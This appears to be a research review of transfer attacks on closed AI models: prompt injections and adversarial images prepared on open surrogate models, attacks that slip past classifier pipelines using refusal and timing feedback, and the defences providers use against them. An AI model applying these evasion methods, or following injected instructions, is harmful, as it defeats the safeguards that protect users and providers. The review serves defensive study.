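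The team also asked providers to switch off any filters that normally run in front of their models, so the Qwen3 VL attacks failed on Opus because of the model and its training, not because of a safeguard classifier. The lack of filters also means that the 44% to 81% rates for Opus attacks on other models may overstate what would happen on a live service. The contest does not cover agents designed so that outside text cannot trigger sensitive actions.

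### Attacker models trained on closed targets

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) find a similar asymmetry without human players. They trained a small language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one worked on a target. They tested it on 560 cases and counted a case as breached if any of ten injections succeeded.

After training that ended with attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker model also succeeded on six models it had never trained against. It breached 21.8% of cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna and 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the easiest of the six. Before the training, it had breached almost none. The attacker model writes a new injection for each case, so its skill at writing injections transferred, rather than any fixed text.

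Training on a weak target was much less reliable. An attacker model first trained against GPT-4o mini, an old model that was easy to hijack, breached GPT-5.6-Luna in only 1.4% of cases, even after further training against Luna itself. Starting with another small model worked far better, so a weak target can still be useful for training.

The study also found strong transfer between versions of one closed model. An attacker model further trained on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 breached 82.3% of cases on that version and 73.9% on its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, although Meta had reported that 1.3 resists injection better.

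This gives little help to someone who has only open models. Yin and colleagues trained only against closed models, which required many queries to a provider's service. The study supports the idea that attacks learned on robust models carry over widely, but it doesn't test whether a robust open model could serve the same purpose. It also didn't target any Claude model.

That omission matters because closed models still differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports prompt-injection benchmark results for models released by July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time on Claude Opus 5, 16.5% on Muse Spark, 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures do not measure transfer from open models. But if the target's robustness matters as much as the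 contest suggests, an injection prepared on an open model would be much more likely to work on some of these models than on others.

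## Altered images sent to closed models

Altered images have transferred to current closed models far more reliably than prompt injections, and more consistently than text jailbreaks. In the main studies, researchers slightly alter an ordinary picture until public vision models treat it like a second picture, the decoy. They then send the altered picture to a closed model and ask for a description. The attack succeeds if the model describes the decoy. In one example from Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both described an altered photo of a butterfly as showing someone sleeping in bed with cats.

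People often miss the alteration even when they are looking for one. In a test reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), participants spotted 42% of the altered images and correctly judged 98% of the unaltered ones to be unaltered. Halving the permitted alteration reduced the share of altered images they spotted to 27%.

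### Over 90% on OpenAI's models in 2025

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported the first very high success rates. They used public models to alter 100 images, then sent the images to closed models. The attack succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% with the reasoning model o1, 78% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier attack in the same comparison succeeded on 42% of images with GPT-4o.

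The team had the closed model describe both the altered picture and the decoy. A language model then scored how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success, which is a loose standard. The team also checked the descriptions against keywords that people had chosen for each decoy. On GPT-4o, 82% of descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% matched more than half and only 13% matched all of them. The 95% success rate therefore includes many descriptions that only roughly resembled the decoy.

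### An average of 77% in 2026

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 pictures and required a similarity score above 0.5. Their only surrogates were three public image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, all from versions of CLIP, a type of model trained to match pictures with captions. The attack succeeded on 77.2% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 81.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The average across ten models was 77.1%.

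The paper calls all ten models commercial but describes four of them (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight. The attack averaged 81% on the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, which the paper lists as proprietary, so those four do not inflate the overall average. The lowest rate in the study was 49%, on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, which was not among the ten.

The judge does not seem to have counted many failed attacks as successes, because two older methods scored in the same way had average success rates of only 2.1% and 0.6% across the ten models.

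The altered pictures also misled models that had to answer a specific question about the image. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1% on the altered ones. However, when the attackers could change each pixel only half as much, the attack's average success rate on the same six models fell from 81% to 48%.

The headline result may be inflated because Nie and colleagues tried four versions of one part of their method on these six models and used the best as the default. The other three versions still succeeded 73% to 76% of the time, so this choice can't have raised the result much.

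Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory as the 2025 study, tested an improved version of that method on newer models. With the old threshold of 0.3, it succeeded on 97% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 98% with Grok 4.7 and 95% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded less often with OpenAI's models, on 60% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 76% with GPT-6 Luna.

These rates are based on 100 pictures and are less exact than they look. Another comparison in the same paper gives 58% instead of 76% for GPT-6 Luna. In a larger test with 1,000 pictures, the rates on the three OpenAI models were 52% to 61%. Nie and colleagues also ran the improved method and measured an average of 65.5% on their ten models, even with the stricter threshold, so the basic finding does not depend on one laboratory.

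### Newer models or a stricter criterion

In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the original 2025 method averaged only 36.2%. The threshold for success had also risen from 0.3 to 0.5, so the low average on its own doesn't show that closed models had become much more resistant since 2025. Under the 2026 scoring instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. Only Li and colleagues would have counted such a pair as a success.

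Zhao and colleagues reran the 2025 method on newer models with the original threshold, which helps to separate the two explanations.

| Developer | Li and colleagues, score above 0.3 | Nie and colleagues, score above 0.5 | Zhao and colleagues, score above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95%, o1 94% | GPT-5.4 29% | GPT-5 93–98%, GPT-6 Astra 40%, GPT-6.1 Sol 40%, GPT-6 Luna 24% |
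| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 43% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 85% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 78% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 38% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 88% |
| xAI | not tested | Grok 4.3 38% | Grok 4.7 95% |

The success rate did not fall on Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was misled slightly more often under the strict threshold than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was under the loose one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was far easier to mislead than either. For Google, the stricter threshold is probably the main reason for the drop, since a later Gemini model was as vulnerable as the 2025 one when the threshold was 0.3. The choice of images also affects the rate, which for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 72% on the larger set of 1,000 images, compared with 88% on the smaller set.

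OpenAI's models seem to have become more resistant between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The judge also changed between those tests, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, and a stricter judge would lower the success rates. But the new judge still counted 85% to 95% of attacks on the Claude, Grok and Gemini models as successful, so it is unlikely to account for a fall to 40% or less. The paper does not explain what OpenAI changed. The resistance is only partial, because a version of the improved attack with a wider set of public surrogates succeeded 73% to 83% of the time on the same three OpenAI models.

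GPT-5.4 is harder to place because no one has published its result at the lower threshold. Its average similarity score gives a rough limit. The 2025 method averaged 0.325 on GPT-5.4, and 29.1% of the pictures scored above 0.5. If *q* is the share that scored above 0.3, then

0.5 × 0.291 + 0.3 × (*q* − 0.291) ≤ 0.325,

which means that *q* is at most 89%. The success rate at the old threshold could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 89%. At the upper end, the criterion would explain nearly all of the drop from 95%, and at the lower end it would explain none.

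### Why public encoders can stand in for closed models

Li and colleagues argue that vision-language models interpret images in partly similar ways, whatever their training data, because they all have to identify the main objects in a picture. An alteration that carries the recognisable features of a decoy should therefore affect many models. The team found that alterations from earlier, failed attacks looked more like uniform noise. In about 20% of cases, closed models described the altered pictures with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract", as if they had detected something odd but could not identify it.

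Nie and colleagues looked for this shared organisation directly. They gave 1,000 captioned photographs to two of the CLIP surrogates and two open vision-language models, and compared how each model arranged the pictures relative to one another. The arrangements were similar in the later layers of the encoders, and some of the closest matches were between layers just before the last. This is evidence that public encoders resemble other open models. Outsiders can't make the same measurement inside GPT-5.4 or Claude, so they have to infer from the attack's success that closed models' encoders are similar too.

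The two older methods that averaged 2.1% and 0.6% also used public encoders, including one of the same CLIP models. Whether an attack transfers evidently depends on how the attackers use the surrogate as well as how closely it resembles the target.

### Why these images transfer when image jailbreaks did not

These results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that images optimised to jailbreak one open model hardly ever worked on another. Testing on closed rather than open models doesn't explain the difference, because the attack by Nie and colleagues also worked on open models, succeeding on 95.5% of pictures with LLaVA 1.6 and 90.4% with InternVL 3.5.

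A more likely reason is that no ordinary picture gets a model to give forbidden help, so a jailbreak image has nothing to imitate. An attacker who wants a misreading only has to make one picture resemble another, and the model then responds as it normally would to the second picture.

The mathematics of transfer suggests why this could matter. Let *e*(*x*) be the list of numbers that a public encoder produces for a picture *x*, and let *d* be the decoy. The attacker looks for a small alteration δ that makes the distance

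‖*e*(*x* + δ) − *e*(*d*)‖

small. Now suppose that a closed model's encoder produces the same numbers after a rotation *Q*. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so

‖*Qe*(*x* + δ) − *Qe*(*d*)‖ = ‖*e*(*x* + δ) − *e*(*d*)‖.

The altered picture therefore lies just as close to the decoy inside the closed model. The rest of that model was trained on its own encoder's numbers, so it should describe the altered picture much as it would describe the decoy. This would explain how the attack can succeed even if the two models use entirely different internal coordinates. According to the proof by Gupta and colleagues, that difference would stop an attack on the internal numbers themselves.

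A jailbreak image may lack this advantage because it might depend on how one language model reacts to unusual numbers from its connector.

This explanation is inferred from separate studies, none of which tested it. Real encoders are not exact rotations of one another. Nie and colleagues measured similarity on ordinary photographs, and two encoders that agree on those may still disagree on altered ones. Nie and colleagues also say that such similarity does not guarantee transfer to an unseen model. A direct test would involve preparing both kinds of image on the same surrogates and sending them to the same closed models.

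### Content moderation

Nie and colleagues tested whether misreadings could defeat content moderation. They altered pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing image moderation, and asked two closed models whether each picture was unsafe. The pictures covered violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content.

GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe pictures when they were unaltered, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7%. With the alterations, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. The models often justified their verdicts by describing harmless content, and one described a violent picture as a decorated kitchen.

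These are strong results against two capable models, but the test used general-purpose models as moderators. It did not measure how well the attack would work on a specialised moderation system, or on a platform that also uses captions, user reports and account history.

### Specialised images and shopping agents

Zhao and colleagues tried their attack on chest X-rays and aerial photographs, which look very different from everyday pictures. On X-rays, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4o, 83% against Claude 3.7 and 95% against Gemini 2.5. The decoys were still everyday scenes, and a doctor would notice if a model described an X-ray as a street. The test therefore does not establish that an attacker could produce a believable wrong diagnosis.

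*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested whether a misleading picture could change a model's decision. On each of 200 simulated shopping pages, a model had to choose the cheaper of two products, and the attackers altered the photo of the expensive one. Although the price was still visible, three closed models from 2024 chose the expensive product in 41% (GPT-4o), 39% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of cases, compared with 2% when the photo was unaltered. A visible "Best Deal" label was less effective, leading the models to choose the expensive product in 13% to 19% of cases.

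These rates are well below those for misdescription, which fits the idea that transfer becomes harder as the attacker needs a more specific result. The comparison is loose, though, because the targets, surrogates and size of the alterations all differed. Qian and Kang also made the attack easier by assuming that a dishonest merchant would know the page's layout, and they simplified the model's task to a single choice instead of a purchase over several steps.

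### Reasoning before the answer

In published tests, longer reasoning did not reliably protect models from these attacks. In 2025, Li and colleagues got almost the same attack success rates on the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 (35% and 37%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (81% and 78%). When Zhao and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, the 2025 method's success rate fell slightly, from 98% to 93%, while the improved method's rate stayed at 96% or more.

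Nie and colleagues found that the rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. In one example, the model described the picture correctly when it answered immediately but described the decoy after reasoning. They warn that reasoning can amplify the error. With only a hundred pictures, a six-point rise could easily be chance, so the result better supports the weaker conclusion that extra reasoning does not reliably help.

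Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes place only in text, after the vision component has misread the picture. Responses from OpenAI's o3 partly support this. Zhao and colleagues report that o3 sometimes mentioned suspicious marks in an altered picture, but its final answer still followed the decoy. The attack succeeded on 98% of pictures.

### Image preprocessing and other defenses

A service can also process each picture before the model receives it, to try to destroy the alteration. Zhao and colleagues tested two methods. JPEG compression discards fine detail to make a file smaller. Diffusion purification adds noise to the picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, which can also remove the alteration. The table gives the success rate of their improved attack on three models from 2024 and 2025.

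| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression made little difference except on Gemini. Light purification helped much more on Claude than on GPT-4o, and only heavy purification stopped nearly all the attacks on every model.

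Zhao and colleagues note that heavy purification comes close to generating the picture anew, so it may also remove small print, faces or other details that users need the model to see. The paper gives no figures for how well the models handled ordinary pictures after purification, so it is hard to judge whether a provider could use the method in practice. The team also didn't design its attack to get past these defenses, so the low success rates may not hold against an attacker who expects them.

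Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues report testing preprocessing on the newer closed models. Providers may already process images in ways they do not disclose, which could explain the lower rates on GPT-6. A different vision component or different training could explain them equally well.

For shopping agents, Qian and Kang tested encoders trained to resist altered images, which only partially lowered the attack's success rate. Combining these encoders with a step that verifies a choice before the agent acts brought the rate below 10%, but the agents then made somewhat more mistakes on unaltered pages. Replacing an encoder requires access to the model, so the tests were probably on open agents, where the attack had succeeded about 80% of the time. A company that builds a shopping agent on a closed model could add the verification step itself, but only the model's provider could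 replace the encoder.

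## Defences a provider can place around an API

A surrogate attack on a live service must meet four conditions, and it fails if any one is not met. The attacker needs a surrogate that shares weaknesses with the target. An attack prepared on that surrogate must also work on the target. The attacker must then deliver it, often more than once. Finally, the result must be useful, which means accurate harmful help for a jailbreak and a completed action for a hijacked agent.

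Providers can't recall the open models that attackers practise on, but they can weaken each link.

| Defense | Link it weakens | Kind of evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private safeguard classifiers | Carry-over, useful result | Thousands of hours of attacks by testers | Protection is strong only for the misuse they cover |
| Switching to a weaker model | Useful result | A provider's tests of what the model can do | The weaker model may still help |
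| Uniform refusals | Carry-over, by hiding why a try failed | Recommended by one study, with little direct testing | No effect on an attack that works the first time |
| Running small models first | Delivery | One study of older open models | Some attacks may fail on small models |
| Monitoring, rate limits and bans | Delivery | Arithmetic and a few tests of repeated tries | A finished attack needs few requests |
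| Rapid patching | Delivery, once the attack is known | Scattered cases | The provider has to learn of the attack |
| Detecting distillation | Similar surrogate | Providers' own counts | Ordinary open models remain available |
| Restricting agents | Useful result | Few tests | Agents become slower or less capable |

Image preprocessing, which can remove an alteration before the model receives the picture, also acts on delivery.

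### Safeguard classifiers

A classifier is a second model that the attacker must defeat, and usually nobody outside the company can download it. A jailbreak prepared on an open chat model has only overcome that model's refusals. It may also overcome the closed model's refusals and still fail because the classifier blocks the prompt or the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic design named for its "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The developers use the list to generate artificial training examples, so they can cover a new threat by changing the list and generating more. They also train the classifiers on a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. One classifier screens the user's input, and a second screens the answer while the model is writing it and can stop the response partway through.

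Screening the model's answers is particularly useful against surrogate attacks. An optimised suffix may make a prompt hard to classify, but the answer is useful to the attacker only if it contains the harmful information. The paper lists the 2023 suffix method among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates. The input classifier adds a second barrier and can also catch attempts to fool the output classifier.

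A successor appeared a year later. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three changes:

- The new classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The previous generation judged answers in isolation, which left weaknesses.
- A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.
- The system adds linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal numbers whether an exchange is harmful.

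The probes could be especially hard for a surrogate attacker to evade, because computing a probe's score requires the target model's internal activations, which an outsider doesn't have.

Together, the changes cut the computation needed to a fortieth of what running the full conversation classifier on everything would take. The system refused 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it to find weaknesses. None of their attacks got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

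That definition of failure is demanding, because an attack that got full answers to three of the eight questions would not have counted, although three answers might be all some attackers want. The result is good evidence that the defence resists universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, but weaker evidence that it resists an attack built for one question.

A provider can also make a classifier stricter, though it will then block more legitimate requests. In a post on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says it set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The classifiers are meant to block all requests for ransomware and other malware. They also block penetration testing and exploit development, which are routine work for security professionals, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access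 to people it can trust. They even block a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

A provider can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that when the cybersecurity classifiers detect cyber use, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in its place. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker who sets off the classifiers and gets past Opus 4.8's own refusals would still get an answer, but the harm would be limited by what Opus 4.8 can do.

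### A test of a whole pipeline

Providers rarely let outsiders examine their filters, so researchers from the nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford built their own. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier before an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and another after it. They tested this pipeline with requests that have no innocent purpose and could lead to severe harm. They counted an answer as a success only if the judge gave it the highest possible harm rating.

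The best classifier was a general-purpose 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, a dedicated safeguard classifier built from the same base model, and cut the success rate of three existing attacks to 0%. A stronger attack designed for such pipelines succeeded on 71% of the requests. It succeeded on 33% when the team prepared it on a different pipeline, without access to the target.

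Testing a filter only with existing attacks can be misleading. The attacks behind the 0% result were designed for models without filters, and the same filter failed on most requests against an attack designed for it. The test also favoured the defender, because the team set each classifier so strictly that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate the team considers impractically high for most uses. At a setting practical for a real provider, more attacks would probably have got through.

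The 33% result is more relevant to surrogate attacks. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best candidates by testing them on individual parts of the target. They argue that an attacker could have tested candidates on the whole pipeline instead, but the reported figure depends on some access to those parts. They also acknowledge that the attack would have failed against a classifier that screens the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's 2025 design already did. The result is therefore evidence that a surrogate attack can get through a filtered service, but only one that waits for the complete answer before screening it.

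McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in two systems that were live in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking their components separately. They don't give success rates for these attacks that are comparable to the 71% and 33%.

### Refusals that give nothing away

The 71% attack relied on knowing which part of the pipeline had blocked a failed attempt. In 2025, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed this, and outsiders could infer it for GPT-5. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that all refusals look alike, whichever component caused them. When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can have the main model write the refusal. Response times can also reveal which component blocked a request, so they also recommend running every request through all the stages, even after an early one flags it.

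Uniform refusals do little against an attack that the attacker finished elsewhere. For that case, the team recommends making the provider's classifiers hard to imitate:

- Keep them private, and don't release close relatives as open models or offer them as a separate moderation service.
- Train them on private data, or build them from a base model that nobody else has, so that they differ from anything an attacker can practise on.

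These recommendations follow the same logic as the research on transfer between models, because a filter that resembles a public one is likely to share its weaknesses. An attacker can also try to train an imitation of the provider's filter to use as a surrogate.

Providers have reason to tell users when a filter blocks a request, because a developer whose harmless request is blocked may otherwise waste hours looking for a fault in their own software. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement implying that Fable 5's interventions for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation are visible to the user. The statement contrasts these with other safeguards, meant to hinder the development of competing models, that weaken the model's work without telling the user. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

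Visible interventions give an attacker the feedback that McKenzie and colleagues want to remove. Anthropic may judge its classifiers strong enough to withstand this, and the red-teaming results offer some support for that view. But no published experiment has compared uniform and informative refusals on the same service, so it isn't clear how much security a provider loses by making its interventions visible.

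### Running small models first

Providers can also use transfer for defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard based on the observation that a jailbreak made for a large model often works on a small one too. When a prompt arrives, one or more small "draft" models each write several quick responses. An existing safeguard classifier then screens the prompt together with these drafts. If it classifies them as unsafe, the service blocks the prompt before the large model writes anything.

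The small model's drafts help because a jailbreak prompt can look harmless by itself. Llama Guard 2 caught only 71.6% of one type of automated jailbreak against Llama 3 70B when it screened the prompts alone. A draft can show what kind of answer the prompt leads to, even if the small model writes it badly.

The team tested whether enough jailbreaks carry over by preparing 30,000 prompts on three open models and running them on six small ones, with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. The transfer rates varied, but jailbreaks produced unsafe drafts at rates distinguishable from those of ordinary prompts. That difference is enough for the classifier to detect a jailbreak that makes only some of the drafts unsafe.

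The method reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with screening the prompt alone. The standard deviation was 32.9%, so the benefit depended heavily on the attack and the models. Compared with screening the large model's finished answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%, so the method probably did worse in some tests, but it cut the time to a response by 97% on Llama 3 70B.

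The method handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the two alternatives. If a live service blocked the other 2%, its refusal rate would be 40 times that of Anthropic's newer classifiers, although the two figures come from different kinds of traffic.

The contest evidence on agents gives some reason to expect this defense to work on stronger models. Attacks that beat the most robust models usually beat weaker ones too, and the defense depends on transfer in that direction. But Cai and colleagues tested older open models. A draft model with a few hundred million parameters may not be able to follow a long, subtle conversation written for a frontier model, and would then produce harmless nonsense. The method was also strongest against 2023-style attacks, which current closed models already resist best.

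### Monitoring and repeated tries

Providers log requests and look for accounts that behave like attackers. This is most useful against query-based attacks, which can produce a long series of refused prompts before one succeeds. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used 7,826 harmful requests and found that attacks that adapt to the target's responses caused most of the remaining successes, while almost all fixed disguises failed. Cutting off an attacker's access to responses therefore removes the more dangerous method against these two models.

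A pure transfer attack leaves the provider much less evidence to find. The attacker prepares it entirely on their own computer, so the provider's logs may contain only one suspicious request, the one that works. A reviewer can ban the account afterwards but can't take back the answer. In the pipeline study, the transferred attack needed at most 40 requests per question, and McKenzie and colleagues expected monitoring to catch it less often than the version that had to query the target throughout.

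Account controls are even less effective against prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions on a web page without having an account with the provider. The text reaches the agent through the victim's account, so a ban would punish the victim instead of the attacker.

Monitoring and rate limits can still restrict how many times an attacker tries. Suppose each try has an independent chance *p* = 2% of success. The chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 64% for 50 tries and 10% for 5. A provider that stops an attacker after 5 tries rather than 50 would therefore remove most of the risk, even without detecting the attack itself.

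The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a failed try usually means the next one is more likely to fail too. If a model refuses a request for reasons that don't change between tries, repeating the request is nearly pointless. In the extreme case, the 2% could mean that 2% of attacks always work and the rest never do. Fifty tries with one attack would then succeed 2% of the time, the same as one try. When some requests are more likely to succeed than others, the true figure is always lower than the formula's, as long as the attacker only repeats the same attack.

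*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* sent 100 harmful requests to several models without any attack, in batches of different sizes, and also tried optimised suffixes up to 15 times. The table also includes the Gray Swan test of prompt injections on Claude Opus 4.5. The "expected" column shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate for the smaller number of tries.

| Test | Success with few tries | Number of tries increased to | Expected if independent | Measured |
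|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, GPT-4o | 7% in 5 tries | 80 | 69% | 11% |
| Plain requests, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% in 5 tries | 80 | 56% | 9% |
| 2023-style suffixes, GPT-4o | 13% in 1 try | 15 | 88% | 15% |
| Strong prompt injections, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% in 1 try | 100 | 99% | 63% |

In the tests with plain requests and suffixes, repetition helped far less than the formula predicts. These models apparently answered a few of the requests fairly reliably and almost never answered the rest. But Vicuna, an old open model, answered 58% of plain requests within 5 tries and 98% within 80. Repetition seems to help more against a model with weak refusals.

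Making more attempts also helped attackers in the Gray Swan test, probably because the test used many strong attacks instead of repeating one. A rate limit protects most when an attacker has many different attacks to try. A surrogate makes such a collection easier to assemble, since the attacker can prepare the attacks in private and then use the permitted attempts on the best ones.

The same reasoning applies to the 33% in the pipeline study. If all 40 tries had been independent and equally likely to work, each would have succeeded about 1% of the time, and a limit of five tries would have cut the 33% to about 5%. If a few requests were easy and the others nearly impossible, the limit would have made much less difference.

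### Bans and patches

If a provider bans an attacker's account, the attack still works from any other account. To stop it, the provider has to patch the weakness by retraining a classifier or changing the model. A closed provider can do this for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people already hold copies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes recent improvements in safeguards partly to companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. AISI attacks models for several developers and reports what it finds. Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

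Anthropic has proposed scoring the severity of reported jailbreaks from 0 to 4 to decide which reports matter most. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. The score can rise if no quick fix exists, for example because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model. The draft therefore allows for weaknesses that will stay open long after the provider learns of them.

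Such a scale may also help settle what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Patching is particularly weak against surrogate attacks because the provider sees nothing of the attack until it is ready. A query-based attacker has to send the provider many failed versions first, and any of them may prompt a fix. Some attacks also keep working after they are disclosed, as the 2023 suffixes did on GPT-3.5.

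### Detecting large-scale distillation

An outsider can make an open model a better surrogate for a closed one by training it on the closed model's answers, a process called distillation. Angell and colleagues showed this with open models as the targets. Providers have mostly fought distillation to stop competitors from copying their models' abilities, but the same defences could also make it harder to build a close surrogate.

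Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so many may have looked unremarkable individually. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

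In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. To detect it, the agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Because distillation campaigns spread their requests over several providers and resellers, the agencies want AI companies to compare what they see. They also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the collected data is less useful.

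Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had tried since early July to extract the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, the record of how a model works through a task before it answers. The operators had manipulated their interactions with the models to make them output this reasoning, without breaking into any database.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) provides the most encouraging figures, with early evidence that new measures have reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. Yang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. However, these figures would not include any campaign that avoided detection.

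A larger limitation is that these results do not measure protection against surrogate attacks. The new measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the reduction as a fall in the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.) Angell and colleagues, however, trained their surrogates on a target's ordinary answers to harmless requests, which any paying customer receives. An attacker who only wants a surrogate with similar weaknesses would probably also need much less data than one building a rival product, and collecting it might not stand out from normal use.

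Other companies may have already done this work for the attacker. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek used answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3, both of which anyone can download. If so, R1 and V3 may be more similar to the closed models than their separate origins suggest. The agent contest gives little sign that this helps attackers in practice, since attacks that had succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1, a later version of V3, did poorly on Claude Opus 4.5. However, the contest used text written by people, and optimised attacks might transfer differently.

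Detection also produces false alarms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers' false positive rate is below 0.1%, but says that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and still charge for it. A customer who sends a million harmless requests a month could therefore have up to 1,000 of them blocked.

A mistaken accusation can be worse than a blocked request. In November 2026, an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said that the company trained no models and that its automated software tests might have triggered the alarm. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) found no evidence to confirm the story, and Anthropic had not commented. Still, software tests do send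 many similar requests on a schedule, and a provider that lowers its threshold to catch smaller collections of answers will flag more customers who run such tests.

### Restricting what agents may do

The defenses described so far are meant to prevent attacks on the model from succeeding. An agent's builder can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the model can do in those cases.

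The simplest restriction is to give the agent fewer powers. An agent that summarises emails doesn't need the power to send money, and without it, hidden instructions to send money would fail. Another restriction is to require the user's approval before any payment, deletion or message to a new recipient. A stricter design fixes the permitted actions before the agent reads any outside material, so nothing in that material can add an action. Ordinary software around the model enforces all of these restrictions, so they work the same way whether the attacker prepared the injection on an open surrogate or on the target itself.

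There is little evidence on how much these designs help against transferred attacks. Qian and Kang's step for verifying a shopping agent's choice helped against altered product photos, but they combined it with more robust image encoders. Requiring user approval for every sensitive action would pause the agent much as GPT-5's own questions did in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but its value depends on how often users approve actions without checking them.

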